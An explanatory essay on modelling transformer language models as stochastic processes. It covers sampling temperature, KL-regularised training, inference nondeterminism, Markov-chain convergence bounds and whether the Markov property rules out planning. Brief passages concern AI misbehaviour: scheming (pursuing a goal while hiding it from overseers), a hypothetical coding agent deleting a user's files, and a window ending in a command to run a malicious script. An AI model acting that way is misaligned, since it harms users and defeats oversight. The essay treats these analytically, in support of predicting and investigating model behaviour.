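# What formal models of transformers as stochastic processes imply for predicting their behaviour

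## How a transformer generates text and what a formal model of it could predict

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all such models in use are transformers, a neural-network design whose central operation, attention, combines information from different places in the text.

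A program that repeats a random draw is a stochastic process, a kind of object mathematicians have studied for more than a century. Other researchers describe the same program as a Bayesian predictor, which infers the hidden source of a text from the words so far, or as a shallow circuit, which can do only a limited amount of computation between one word and the next. Each description is a formal model, a mathematical object that is simpler than the real program and that one can prove theorems about. Formal models matter for AI safety because developers cannot test a transformer on every input it will meet, so a theorem that ruled out some dangerous behaviour on untested inputs would be very useful. Whether any existing theorem does this depends on details of how the program generates text.

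### One forward pass

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary size, V, is usually in the tens or hundreds of thousands. A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes a context and produces a probability distribution over the next token.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives exact definitions of the steps outlined here. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. The match between one position's query and another position's key determines a weight, and each position receives the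 weighted average of the values. A mask excludes later positions from this average, so information flows only forwards through the text. The feed-forward part applies the same small network to each position separately. Each part adds its output to the position's existing vector. Because the number of layers does not grow with the length of the text, complexity theorists can compare a forward pass to a circuit of constant depth.

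*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example in which a customer-support model reads the three tokens "refund order please". At the last position, attention puts 44% of its weight on "order", 31% on "refund" and 25% on "please", so the vector there reflects the whole request. After the final layer, the network compares this vector with a learned vector for each of the V vocabulary entries, producing one raw score, called a logit, per entry.

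### From scores to text

The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, z_V into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, the number that divides the scores before sampling. Hydari and Iqbal's toy model has only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action, with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The same scores give quite different behaviour at different temperatures:

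| Next action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Raising the temperature from the lowest value to the highest increases the probability of a flat denial from roughly one in a thousand to one in thirteen, without any change to the network. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

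Many deployments also truncate the distribution before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With T = 1 and p = 0.95, the toy model keeps its first three actions (0.637 + 0.202 + 0.142 = 0.981) and can no longer deny the request.

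The sampler appends the chosen token to the context and the network runs again, until the sampler draws a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The context window, written K, is the largest number of tokens the model can take as input at once; Kolaitis and Sengupta mention 256,000 as a typical large value. Most current models also use this loop to produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model generates and then uses as input before giving its answer. Each extra token adds a forward pass that can build on the earlier ones, so a model with a chain of thought can carry out longer computations than one that must answer immediately.

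A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. In the notation of *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026), lightly simplified:

P(t₁ … tₘ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of a text, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a text with probability 0.09. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) instead defines a language model as a probability distribution over complete strings and derives the next-token probabilities from it. The probability that z comes next after y is the probability that a text begins with y and then z, divided by the probability that it begins with y. The two definitions are equivalent as long as generation eventually ends.

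The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of only twenty tokens, and almost any particular long text is extremely improbable, including the one the model will produce. Useful predictions therefore concern the total probability of a set of texts, such as all the replies in which the support agent grants the refund.

### What training optimises

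Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to predict existing text. Log loss measures how well theModel predicts each token, and is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the training distribution, which is the distribution of contexts from which the examples come.

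Part of the cost is unavoidable, because text is not fully predictable. The avoidable part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the data distribution P to the model's distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the next word is "yes" or "no" with equal probability (P), and a model gives them probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 (Q). Then
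KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.144.
The model's average log loss is 0.837, of which 0.693 comes from the randomness of the next word and 0.144 from the model's error. Swapping P and Q gives 0.131, so the order matters.

Lowering this quantity makes a model resemble its training text, but does not necessarily make it truthful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a model to resemble its training text leads it to produce falsehoods even when that text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to invent birthdays in at least 20% of cases.

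Bayes' rule is the other piece of probability that the formal models rely on. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

Suppose one text in ten is a recipe, and "simmer" occurs in 40% of recipes and 1% of other texts. The probability that a text containing "simmer" is a recipe is then P(recipe | "simmer") = 0.4 · 0.1 / (0.4 · 0.1 + 0.01 · 0.9) ≈ 0.82. A good predictor of text should behave as though it had made this calculation, because recipes continue differently from news reports.

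A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, is rarely what the public uses. Developers first fine-tune it on chosen demonstrations, which keeps log loss as the objective and changes the data. Then they often apply reinforcement learning, and that changes the objective itself: the model writes texts, a reward function r scores them, and training raises the expected score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum of this objective puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or spreads it over several if they tie. That holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A common remedy subtracts a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model π₀. The optimum is then

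π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule again, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Take a model that gives a correct answer 10% of the time, and a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. With β = 0.25 the optimum is correct 86% of the time; with β = 0.1, 99.96%. A weak penalty thus permits nearly the same collapse as no penalty, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that the target distribution concentrates in this way under settings that practitioners commonly use.

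Real training runs need not reach the optimum, though. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of post-training, drawing sixteen answers per prompt on fifteen tasks and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. The version that reasons before answering lost 62% of the base model's diversity during fine-tuning on demonstrations, where log loss was still the objective. Its reinforcement stage had no KL penalty, and diversity rose slightly. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Results on grade-school arithmetic were closer to the theory. For the version that answers directly, the reinforcement stage alone removed 37% of the original diversity. The theorem about the optimum is correct, but it was a poor guide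 to which stage would reduce these models' diversity most.

### The network, the sampling process and the deployed system

People use "the model" for at least three different things, and a theorem about one can be false of another. The first is the fixed network, a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next one. Shanahan (2024) starts from this "bare-bones" model in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. It has no behaviour until a larger program calls it. The second is the random process that produces text when a loop samples tokens from the network's distribution and appends them to the sequence. The third is a deployed system, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, which combines this process with users, tools and stored files.

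Given the same tokens, weights and arithmetic, a transformer computes the same scores. Randomness enters with the sampler, and even there it is usually pseudo-random. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same settings and the same seed must write the same text, token by token. A deployed agent's behaviour is much harder to reproduce. In Hydari and Iqbal's account, its next step depends on the user's goal, the conversation, retrieved documents, the available tools and the state of the outside world, and a program has to parse the model's text into an action before anything happens. A database may have changed since the last run. A few different tokens in a query can also select different customers, after which the two runs have little in common.

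A deployed system can behave differently from the formal process it implements. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model was asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. In theory the answers should all match, but there were 80 different ones. They all agreed for 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of the result. In this experiment the order depended on how many requests the server was handling at once, and a tiny change in the scores can decide between two nearly tied tokens. With routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test the best deterministic version took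 42 seconds against the usual 26. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the problem in both production and offline use.

At temperature 0, greedy decoding with exact arithmetic therefore always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but many paid services can give different ones.

### When a formal model constrains a prediction

A formal model constrains a prediction if it rules out some observable outcome, under assumptions that someone can check for a real system. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) usefully labels the links between physics and language models as proved, measured or conjectured. These labels describe how strong the evidence is, and a proved claim can still fail to rule out any observable outcome.

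Under softmax sampling, every text has some positive probability. The exponential function is never zero, so softmax gives every token a positive probability, and a product of positive numbers is positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a similar result for post-training. If the original model gives every option non-zero probability, so does the optimum under a KL penalty. These results apply to dangerous texts, such as instructions for making weapons, but they don't measure the risk because they don't specify how large the probability is. A token whose score is 40 below the top one has a probability under 10⁻¹⁷ at temperature 1, and the claim doesn't distinguish it from a token with a probability of one half. No observation could count against the claim, since it would hold even if the dangerous text failed to appear in a trillion attempts. It is false for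 deployments that use top-k or top-p sampling, because the excluded tokens have probability zero.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure confidence by asking a model the same question many times at temperature 1, grouping the answers by meaning and taking the share of the largest group. The model is calibrated if, among questions where that share is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

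Their argument is based on log loss. If the model were right on only 60% of those questions, it could lower its loss with a simple change: moving some probability away from the majority answer whenever confidence is 70%. Pretraining should already have found any improvement that is easy to learn. For this one to be easy, the model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such improvements. They assume that pretraining finds the easy ones, which is plausible but only partly supported by theory.

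The prediction is falsifiable because it rules out large gaps between confidence and accuracy in base models that answer in a word or a sentence. It does not rule them out after post-training or with a chain of thought. In tests of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, the base models with short answers were reliably calibrated and the other configurations were not.

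So the claim passes, and anyone who knows a model's training history can check most of its conditions. But those conditions exclude most of the systems people use in 2026, which have gone through post-training and reason in text before they answer. The argument also applies only if the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining data, so even for a base model it gives no guarantee about kinds of questions that were rare in that data.

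## In what sense a language model is a Markov chain

The calibration result depends on what a model has learned, so it gives no guarantee where training data are scarce. A description of the sampling loop holds whatever the model has learned. If a language model is a Markov chain, it is one on every input, including untested ones, and a large body of theorems applies to it. Whether it is one depends on what we count as the chain's state, and the best-known theorems also need assumptions that most deployed systems violate.

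### Definitions

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Suppose the chance of sun tomorrow is 0.9 if today is sunny and 0.5 if today is rainy, whatever the weather was before. The state is then today's weather. If the chance depended on the weather of the last k days, the process would be a Markov chain of order k. We can turn any chain of order k into an ordinary one by treating its last k states as a single state. The argument for treating language models as Markov chains relies on this conversion.

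The transition matrix has one row per state, which lists the probability of each possible next state. In the weather example, the rows are (0.9, 0.1) for sunny and (0.5, 0.5) for rainy. The n-th power of the matrix gives the probabilities of moving between states in n steps. A stationary distribution is a distribution over states that a step leaves unchanged. For the weather it is 5/6 sunny and 1/6 rainy, because 5/6 · 0.9 + 1/6 · 0.5 = 5/6.

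An absorbing set is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it has entered. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within a chosen distance of the stationary distribution, whatever the starting state. In the weather example, the distribution comes within 0.01 after five days, so knowing that today is sunny barely helps to forecast the weather a week ahead. If a language model had a short mixing time, the prompt would soon have little effect on the output.

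### The choice of state

A language model is not a Markov chain if the state is only the latest token. Zekri (2025) illustrates this in seminar slides with the phrase "I am the danger", where the probability of "danger" after "the" depends on the words before "the".

A language model is a Markov chain if its state is the window of the last K tokens. *Transformers as Markov processes* checks this step by step against a standard implementation. The weights stay the same between steps, and the software crops longer text to its last K tokens before running the network. The probabilities for the next window therefore depend only on the current one. The same process described token by token is a Markov chain of order K.

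Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, calls the fixed network "static GPT" and the sampling process "dynamic GPT". When the window is full, each step of the process adds a token at the end and deletes one from the beginning. Nardo argues that people wrongly ignore the deletion. If the window holds 2,048 zeros, the most likely next token is another zero, and adding it while deleting the oldest one leaves the window unchanged. A person watching might see 5,000 zeros, but that count cannot affect what comes next.

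Andrej Karpathy built a chain of this kind small enough to draw in a 2023 notebook. *GPT 是如何工作的* (ArthurChiao, 2023) is a Chinese translation of it. The model behind the chain is a transformer with 12,656 parameters, two possible tokens and a window of three tokens, so it has eight possible full windows. Before training, every transition had a probability near one half. Karpathy then trained the model for 50 steps on the string 111101111011110. In that string, 1 always follows 101, and the trained model gave 1 a probability of 79% there. After 111, the string continues equally often with 0 and 1, and the model gave them probabilities of 55% and 45%.

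The window 000 never occurs in the training string, but the model moved from it to 001 with a probability of about 73%, which is neither an even split nor a frequency found in the data. The Markov property only requires that the row for 000 contain two probabilities that add to 1. When Karpathy sampled twenty tokens, the chain also reached 010, another window absent from the training string.

Another natural choice of state is the whole text so far. The Markov property then holds automatically, since any random process is a Markov chain if its state includes its entire history. But each step makes the text longer, so no state recurs. As generation goes on, the probability of being at any particular text falls to zero, and there is no stationary distribution. Most conversations are in this situation, because they end long before they fill a window of 256,000 tokens and the software deletes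 text only once the window is full.

### A unique long-run distribution

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences of taking the window as the state in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K tokens, their states are all texts of one to K tokens. There are V(Vᴷ − 1)/(V − 1) of these, or 14 for a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three. Each state can lead to only V states, one for each possible next token, so almost all entries in the transition matrix are zero.

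GPT-3, with V = 50,257 and K = 2,048, has about 10⁹⁶²⁸ states. Its transition matrix is too large to store, but Zekri notes that a single forward pass computes any given row. GPT-3's training data came to about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so training could involve only a tiny fraction of the rows, and the network produces the rest by generalising.

Zekri and colleagues prove that this chain has exactly one stationary distribution. Texts shorter than K tokens don't matter in the long run, because the text grows until it fills the window and never gets shorter. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the chain can get from any full window to any other in K steps by producing the target window one token at a time. A finite chain with these properties has a single stationary distribution and converges to it from every prompt. Pakniyat (2026), in a control-theoretic analysis of language models,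 assumes only that the number of windows is finite and concludes that there is at least one stationary distribution.

Zekri and colleagues also bound the speed of convergence. Let ε be the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in exactly K steps. After n steps, with n at least K, the probability of being in any given state differs from its stationary value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

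where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows in n tokens.

Their 14-state toy model was trained on a sequence of 40 digits, in which each new digit is 0 if the previous three add up to an even number and 1 otherwise. At temperature 1, the trained model's chain took about 300 steps to converge. At temperature 2 it took about 30, and at 0.2 it had not converged after a million steps.

The equivalence first appeared in the paper's October 2024 version. The February 2025 revision clarifies that the analysis excludes recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which have no fixed window because they pass a hidden vector from step to step. It also adds two interpretations of the convergence theorem, one of which is that a model that reaches its stationary distribution should repeat itself in a deterministic loop. This doesn't follow, because a model that picked every token uniformly at random would reach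 its stationary distribution as soon as its own tokens had replaced the prompt in the window, and it would never settle into a loop.

The other interpretation is that a higher temperature speeds up convergence and so makes text less coherent. The toy model did converge faster at higher temperatures, but this is hard to reconcile with the interpretation about loops, because a loop is certain under greedy decoding, which is temperature 0.

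### Why the convergence bound is empty at scale

Starting from a given window, K steps lead to one of Vᴷ possible windows, and the probabilities of these add up to 1. The smallest of them cannot be larger than the average, so

ε ≤ V⁻ᴷ.

When ε is small, the bound is close to exp(−2εn/K). It falls to 0.01 when n is about 2.3 · K/ε, which is at least 2.3 · K · Vᴷ. For GPT-3, that is more than 10⁹⁶³¹ tokens. A model writing a thousand tokens a second since the Big Bang would have produced about 4 × 10²⁰. With the same vocabulary and a window of 256,000 tokens, the exponent in the GPT-3 figure would rise from about ten thousand to about 1.2 million.

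None of this shows that real models converge slowly, because the bound can be far too high. A model that picks tokens uniformly at random has ε = V⁻ᴷ and loses all trace of its prompt after K tokens, yet the bound is still 10⁹⁶³¹. A standard argument gives a tighter bound in this case. Since every window leads to every other in K steps with probability at least ε, a share Vᴷ · ε of the probability is the same for all starting points, and the influence of the start shrinks by at least that share every K steps. For the uniform model the share is 1, so the influence is gone after K steps.

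For a real model, this share is tiny. Suppose some sequence of 2,048 tokens is so unnatural that each token has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Then ε is at most 10⁻²⁰⁴⁸⁰ and the share is at most about 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁵², so the sharper bound is uninformative too. Both arguments use only the least likely transition in the matrix, which has almost nothing to do with how the model behaves on typical text.

### A chain small enough to solve

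For example, a model might have a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window two tokens long, so its full windows are 00, 01, 10 and 11. After 00 it writes 1 with probability 0.01. After every other window it writes 0 or 1 with equal probability.

In the long run, the chain enters and leaves each window equally often. It leaves 00 with probability 0.01 per step, and the only other window from which it can enter 00 is 10, with probability one half. The share of time in 10 is therefore 0.02 times the share in 00. Similar equations for 01 and 11 give the same figure. If x is the share of time in 00, then x + 3 · 0.02x = 1, so x = 50/53, or about 94%. A visit to 00 lasts 100 steps on average.

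Temperature changes these numbers sharply. At temperature 1, the odds against leaving 00 are 99 to 1. Dividing the scores by T changes those odds to 99^(1/T) to 1 and leaves even choices even. In the table, "steps to converge" is the number of steps until every state's probability is within 0.01 of its long-run value, whatever the starting window. The last column shows the same calculation for a variant in which 11 is as hard to leave as 00.

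| Temperature | Chance of leaving 00 per step | Mean stay in 00 | Share of time in 00 | Steps to converge | Steps to converge if 11 is sticky too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | about 9,800 | 99.9% | 23 | about 29,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 94% | 21 | about 290 |
| 2 | 0.091 | about 11 | 65% | 13 | about 30 |

When the chain has one sticky window, 00, temperature changes the mean stay there by a factor of almost 900 but barely affects convergence, because every run soon reaches 00 wherever it starts. When it has two sticky windows, the starting point determines which one the chain reaches first, and its influence lasts until the chain has had time to cross between them.

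The toy model of Zekri and colleagues resembles the variant with two sticky windows. A model that followed their even-or-odd rule perfectly would split the eight full windows into four separate loops: 000 alone, 111 alone, 010 alternating with 101, and the remaining four in a cycle. Only mistakes could move it from one loop to another. At temperature 0.2, mistakes are so rare that a million steps are not enough.

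The convergence bound is already loose here. In the version with one sticky window, ε is 0.005 at temperature 1, so the bound guarantees an accuracy of 0.01 only after 920 steps, although 21 are enough.

A real model probably has a great many sets of windows that it seldom leaves. If so, a prompt could affect the output for a very long time, but researchers have to find those sets by experiment.

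### What deployed systems change

The theorem about a unique stationary distribution applies to a process that deletes its oldest token, never stops, receives no text from outside and gives every token a positive probability. Chatbots and coding agents in 2026 usually violate several of these conditions.

A chatbot stops when the sampler draws the end marker. A chain can represent this by letting each finished text lead only to itself. Each finished text is then an absorbing state with its own stationary distribution, and the prompt affects which one the chain ends in, however long it runs. If the software continued past the marker, the chain might converge quickly. Developers often join unrelated training documents with this marker, which trains a model to disregard whatever comes before it. The prompt would therefore lose most of its influence when the first document ended.

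Truncated sampling can destroy uniqueness even in a process that never stops. The proof of uniqueness assumed that the chain can get from every full window to every other, and top-p sampling can make some windows unreachable from others. In the variant with two sticky windows, setting p = 0.95 removes the 1% options, so 00 always continues with 0 and 11 always continues with 1, which makes both windows absorbing. A run ends in endless ones with probability 2/3 if it starts from 01 and 1/3 if it starts from 10.

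Under greedy decoding with a fixed rule for breaking ties, each window has only one possible successor. Pakniyat proves that generation then always ends in a cycle unless something stops it. There are finitely many windows, so one must eventually recur, and the same sequence repeats from then on. The proof bounds the time to the first repetition only by the number of windows, so experiments are needed to find when a real model will start to loop.

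Users and tools add text that the model did not generate. Pakniyat represents a tool call as a jump: generation pauses, the tool runs, and the software adds the result to the context. The contents of the next window then depend on a database or a web page, and the present window does not determine even their probabilities. Karpathy makes the same point about search results and concludes that the finite-state analysis quickly breaks down with outside input. We could restore the Markov property by including the user and the rest of the world in the state. But nobody could write down that chain's transition probabilities, and we would have no reason to expect a unique stationary distribution.

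Two agents with saved memory can have identical windows but different files on disk. They will behave differently as soon as they open those files, so the files belong in the state. Information in a file can also survive any number of deletions from the window, so a fact the agent saved a million tokens ago can still change what it does.

Many agents also summarise old context when the window fills up, and then continue from the summary. The window is still the state if the same model writes the summary and nothing else intervenes, but the step to the next window no longer deletes just one token. One can also treat each whole summary as a single state. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) study chains of this kind, in which each step uses only a fixed prompt template and the previous output. They had models repeatedly rephrase a text, or translate it into another language and back. Some runs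 converged to a small set of recurring outputs, and others kept producing new sentences until the experiment ended. The process can increase or reduce the diversity of sentences, so the Markov structure alone does not determine whether repeated summaries will converge.

Even in a plain sampling loop, the last K tokens are not always the full state. Software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Pakniyat proves that this cache gives exactly the same result as running the network again on the full text, as long as the text only grows. But if the software drops the oldest entries, the full state is the cache rather than the last K tokens, because the remaining vectors in the deeper layers were computed using the dropped tokens. The dependence on server load that Thinking Machines found is another exception, since the transition probabilities change with the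 number of other requests.

### Models that fill in blanks

Masked language models such as BERT predict a missing token from the words on both sides of it. They can also generate text by repeatedly masking a random position and drawing a new token for it. The state is the whole text, whose length never changes, so states can recur and classical Markov chain theory applies directly. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proves that this chain has a unique stationary distribution if every token always has a positive probability.

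That distribution can differ from what the model's individual predictions suggest. Suppose we change "the cat sleeps" into "the dog barks" one word at a time, going through either "the dog sleeps" or "the cat barks". If the predictions all came from a single distribution over sentences, the log-probability ratios would add up to the same total along either route. Sana and colleagues ran 300 such tests on each of five masked models, and the totals differed by 0.64 to 0.80 on average, roughly a factor of two in probability. For GPT-2, which defines a text's probability as a product of next-token probabilities, the difference was exactly zero. No single distribution over sentences fits all of a masked model's predictions, so we have to run the chain to learn what it produces in the long run.

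Sana and colleagues also compared their theorems about mixing speed with experiments. Both theorems are correct, but neither would have been much use for predicting the results. One guarantees fast mixing for BERT only at temperatures above 10, whereas in the experiments mixing became fast at around 1.5 to 2. The other gives a minimum mixing time when the chain has a set of texts that is hard to leave. In 30 runs of 10,000 steps at temperature 1, they found 17 such traps, which lasted 671 steps on average. The longest-lived, a row of fifteen full stops, lasted 4,950 steps, while the theorem's minimum for that trap was 0.014 steps.

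Diffusion language models often use similar predictions. A typical one starts from a text of all blanks and fills them in over a set number of rounds. If it never changes a position once filled, no state recurs before the text is complete, and the theory of stationary distributions is as little use as it is for an ordinary conversation. Models that revise earlier choices are closer to the chain that Sana and colleagues studied, though they too stop after a limited number of rounds.

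### What the bare property forbids

Without the assumptions about deletion, positive probabilities and endless generation, a Markov chain still requires that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. Two runs that reach the same state therefore have the same distribution over continuations, however they got there. A transformer that only extends its text cannot carry anything from one token to the next that the text so far does not already determine.

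Suppose a coding agent deletes a user's files. An investigator who has the complete context can restart the model from just before the deletion a thousand times and measure how often it deletes them again. The Markov property makes the result informative about the original run. The context must include the developer's instructions, any hidden reasoning, the results of tool calls and whatever the agent had saved.

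A fixed context window also rules out some exact predictions. Shalizi's *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) gives the example of a source that produces zeros and ones at random, except that ones always come in blocks of even length. Predicting it perfectly takes one bit of memory, which records whether the number of ones so far in the current block is odd or even. A model with a window of K tokens and no other memory loses that bit once a block of ones fills the window. This is very rare when the window is long. For a window of 2,048 tokens, the chance that a zero is followed by a block of ones long enough to fill it is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about one in 10³⁰⁸.

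Any rule that assigns next-token probabilities to windows produces a Markov chain, so the Markov property places no restriction on the numbers in the transition matrix. Karpathy describes safety as keeping the probability of reaching bad windows close to zero, such as a window that ends in a command to download and run a malicious script. He suggests that a large enough deployment might require a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The Markov property does not help achieve this, because a model that behaves well except when its window contains a particular phrase is still a Markov chain.

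## Whether being a Markov chain stops a model from planning or tracking the world

A common argument takes the Markov property to show that language models cannot plan. If it worked, it would matter a great deal for safety, because a system that cannot plan cannot scheme, that is, pursue a goal while hiding it from the people who oversee it. The argument has three premises:

1. Text sampled from a language model is a Markov chain.
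2. The next step of a Markov chain depends only on its present state.
3. A process whose next step depends only on its present state cannot plan, keep a model of the world or pursue a goal.

Premise 1 is true of a plain sampling loop if the state is the window of the last K tokens, and premise 2 is part of the definition of a Markov chain. Premise 3 is false. It sounds plausible because the states in textbook chains, such as "sunny", are too small to hold a plan, but a window of 256,000 tokens can hold a written plan, a record of what has already failed and a long description of the world. The next-token probabilities can also depend on anything the network computes from that text, such as the likely conclusion of an unfinished argument.

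Every computer with finite memory is a Markov chain in the same sense. Its next state depends only on its current state, which is the full contents of its memory and processor. A chess program that plays against itself and searches ten moves ahead is therefore a Markov chain, so premise 3 would imply that it cannot plan.

The mathematical theory of planning starts from the Markov property. In a Markov decision process, an agent observes a state and picks an action, and the next state depends only on that state and action. The agent can ignore the past and still choose equally good actions, because the current state contains everything relevant to the future. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, describe text generation as a Markov decision process in which the states are contexts, the actions are tokens, and each action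 appends a token to the context.

*Transformers as Markov processes* leaves open whether any relevant limits follow from the Markov property, and suggests that the finite number of states matters more than the order of the chain. That may be right, but a limit that follows only from having finitely many states applies to every physical computer, so it can't show that language models are worse at planning than other programs.

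The Markov property does stop a model from keeping a choice that is neither in the text nor implied by it, even if the model appears to be doing so. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it has picked a secret number from 1 to 100, but doesn't write the number down. Unless the text determines the number, there is no number, and the chatbot calculates each reply to the user's guesses anew. An unwritten plan can persist only if the network can work it out again from the text at each step. This is a weak restriction, since every forward pass will recover a plan that follows from the text.

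### Why writing one token at a time is not short-sighted

A program that commits to each token before it writes the next need not be short-sighted, because any probability distribution over whole texts, however much foresight it reflects, factors into next-token probabilities. Suppose a sentence should continue with "an apple" with probability 0.7 and "a pear" with probability 0.3. A model that reproduces this distribution must write "an" with probability 0.7, although "a" is far more common in English. A model that chose the article by its general frequency would write "a pear" too often, or else write "a apple".

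Blondel and colleagues make the point general by comparing two kinds of model. An energy-based model gives a single score R to a complete response and makes the response's probability proportional to exp(R), so it takes the whole text into account by construction. An autoregressive model, such as a transformer with a sampler, scores one token at a time. They prove an exact one-to-one correspondence between the two sets of scores, under which both models give every text the same probability:

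q(s, y) = r(s, y) + F(s, y)

Here s is the context, y is a possible next token and q is the autoregressive model's score for y. The term r is the part of the whole-text score that y contributes by itself. F is the value of everything that could come after y. If y ends the text, F is zero. Otherwise, it is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q) over all tokens that could follow y. Each of those later q's contains its own F, so F depends on possible continuations all the way to the end of the text.

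In the fruit example, we can give "an apple" a score of ln 7 and "a pear" a score of ln 3, assigning the whole score to the fruit and none to the article. F is then ln 7 for "an" and ln 3 for "a", which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The preference for "an" comes entirely from the scores of the fruits that follow the articles.

Training such a model does not require calculating F explicitly. Blondel and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token log loss and the corresponding loss for energy-based models have the same minimum, attained by the same distribution. In their experiments, which used vocabularies and texts small enough for exact calculation, the two kinds of transformer reached the same loss with nearly identical learning curves. The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is also an energy-based model, so the target of this kind of post-training is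 also a distribution that takes the rest of the text into account.

### The best case for the sceptic

A sceptic can object that these theorems describe the best possible function, which nobody uses in practice. Directly converting an energy-based model into an autoregressive one requires adding up all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. A real network has to approximate F in a fixed number of layers, from the preceding text alone. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their equivalence leaves out optimisation and approximation errors.

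They do bound the effect of such errors. If no score q is off by more than δ in any context that could follow the prompt, the KL divergence between the two distributions over responses of up to T tokens is at most 2Tδ. For a response of 1,000 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 20, so the two probabilities of a typical response could differ by a factor of almost half a billion. The bound also depends on the largest error in any possible context, including contexts unlike the training data, where nobody knows how large the errors are.

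Other critics point to the amount of computation models do. Kambhampati and colleagues, quoted in *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), argue that a system that takes constant time per token cannot do principled reasoning by itself. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) object that next-token training makes a model commit to a single choice at every step and spend as much computation on easy tokens as on hard ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan had earlier argued that the training objective is myopic. Blondel and colleagues answer that the objective is fine but its minimum is hard to reach. They are right, but most of the practical objection stands, because people use the network that training found, whether or not it reaches that minimum.

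The sceptic's best argument is that a network with limited computation may look ahead only where a shortcut makes this easy to compute. This argument doesn't depend on the Markov property. It applies most directly to planning that never appears in the text, because a model that writes a chain of thought can use many forward passes to plan.

### Evidence of planning ahead

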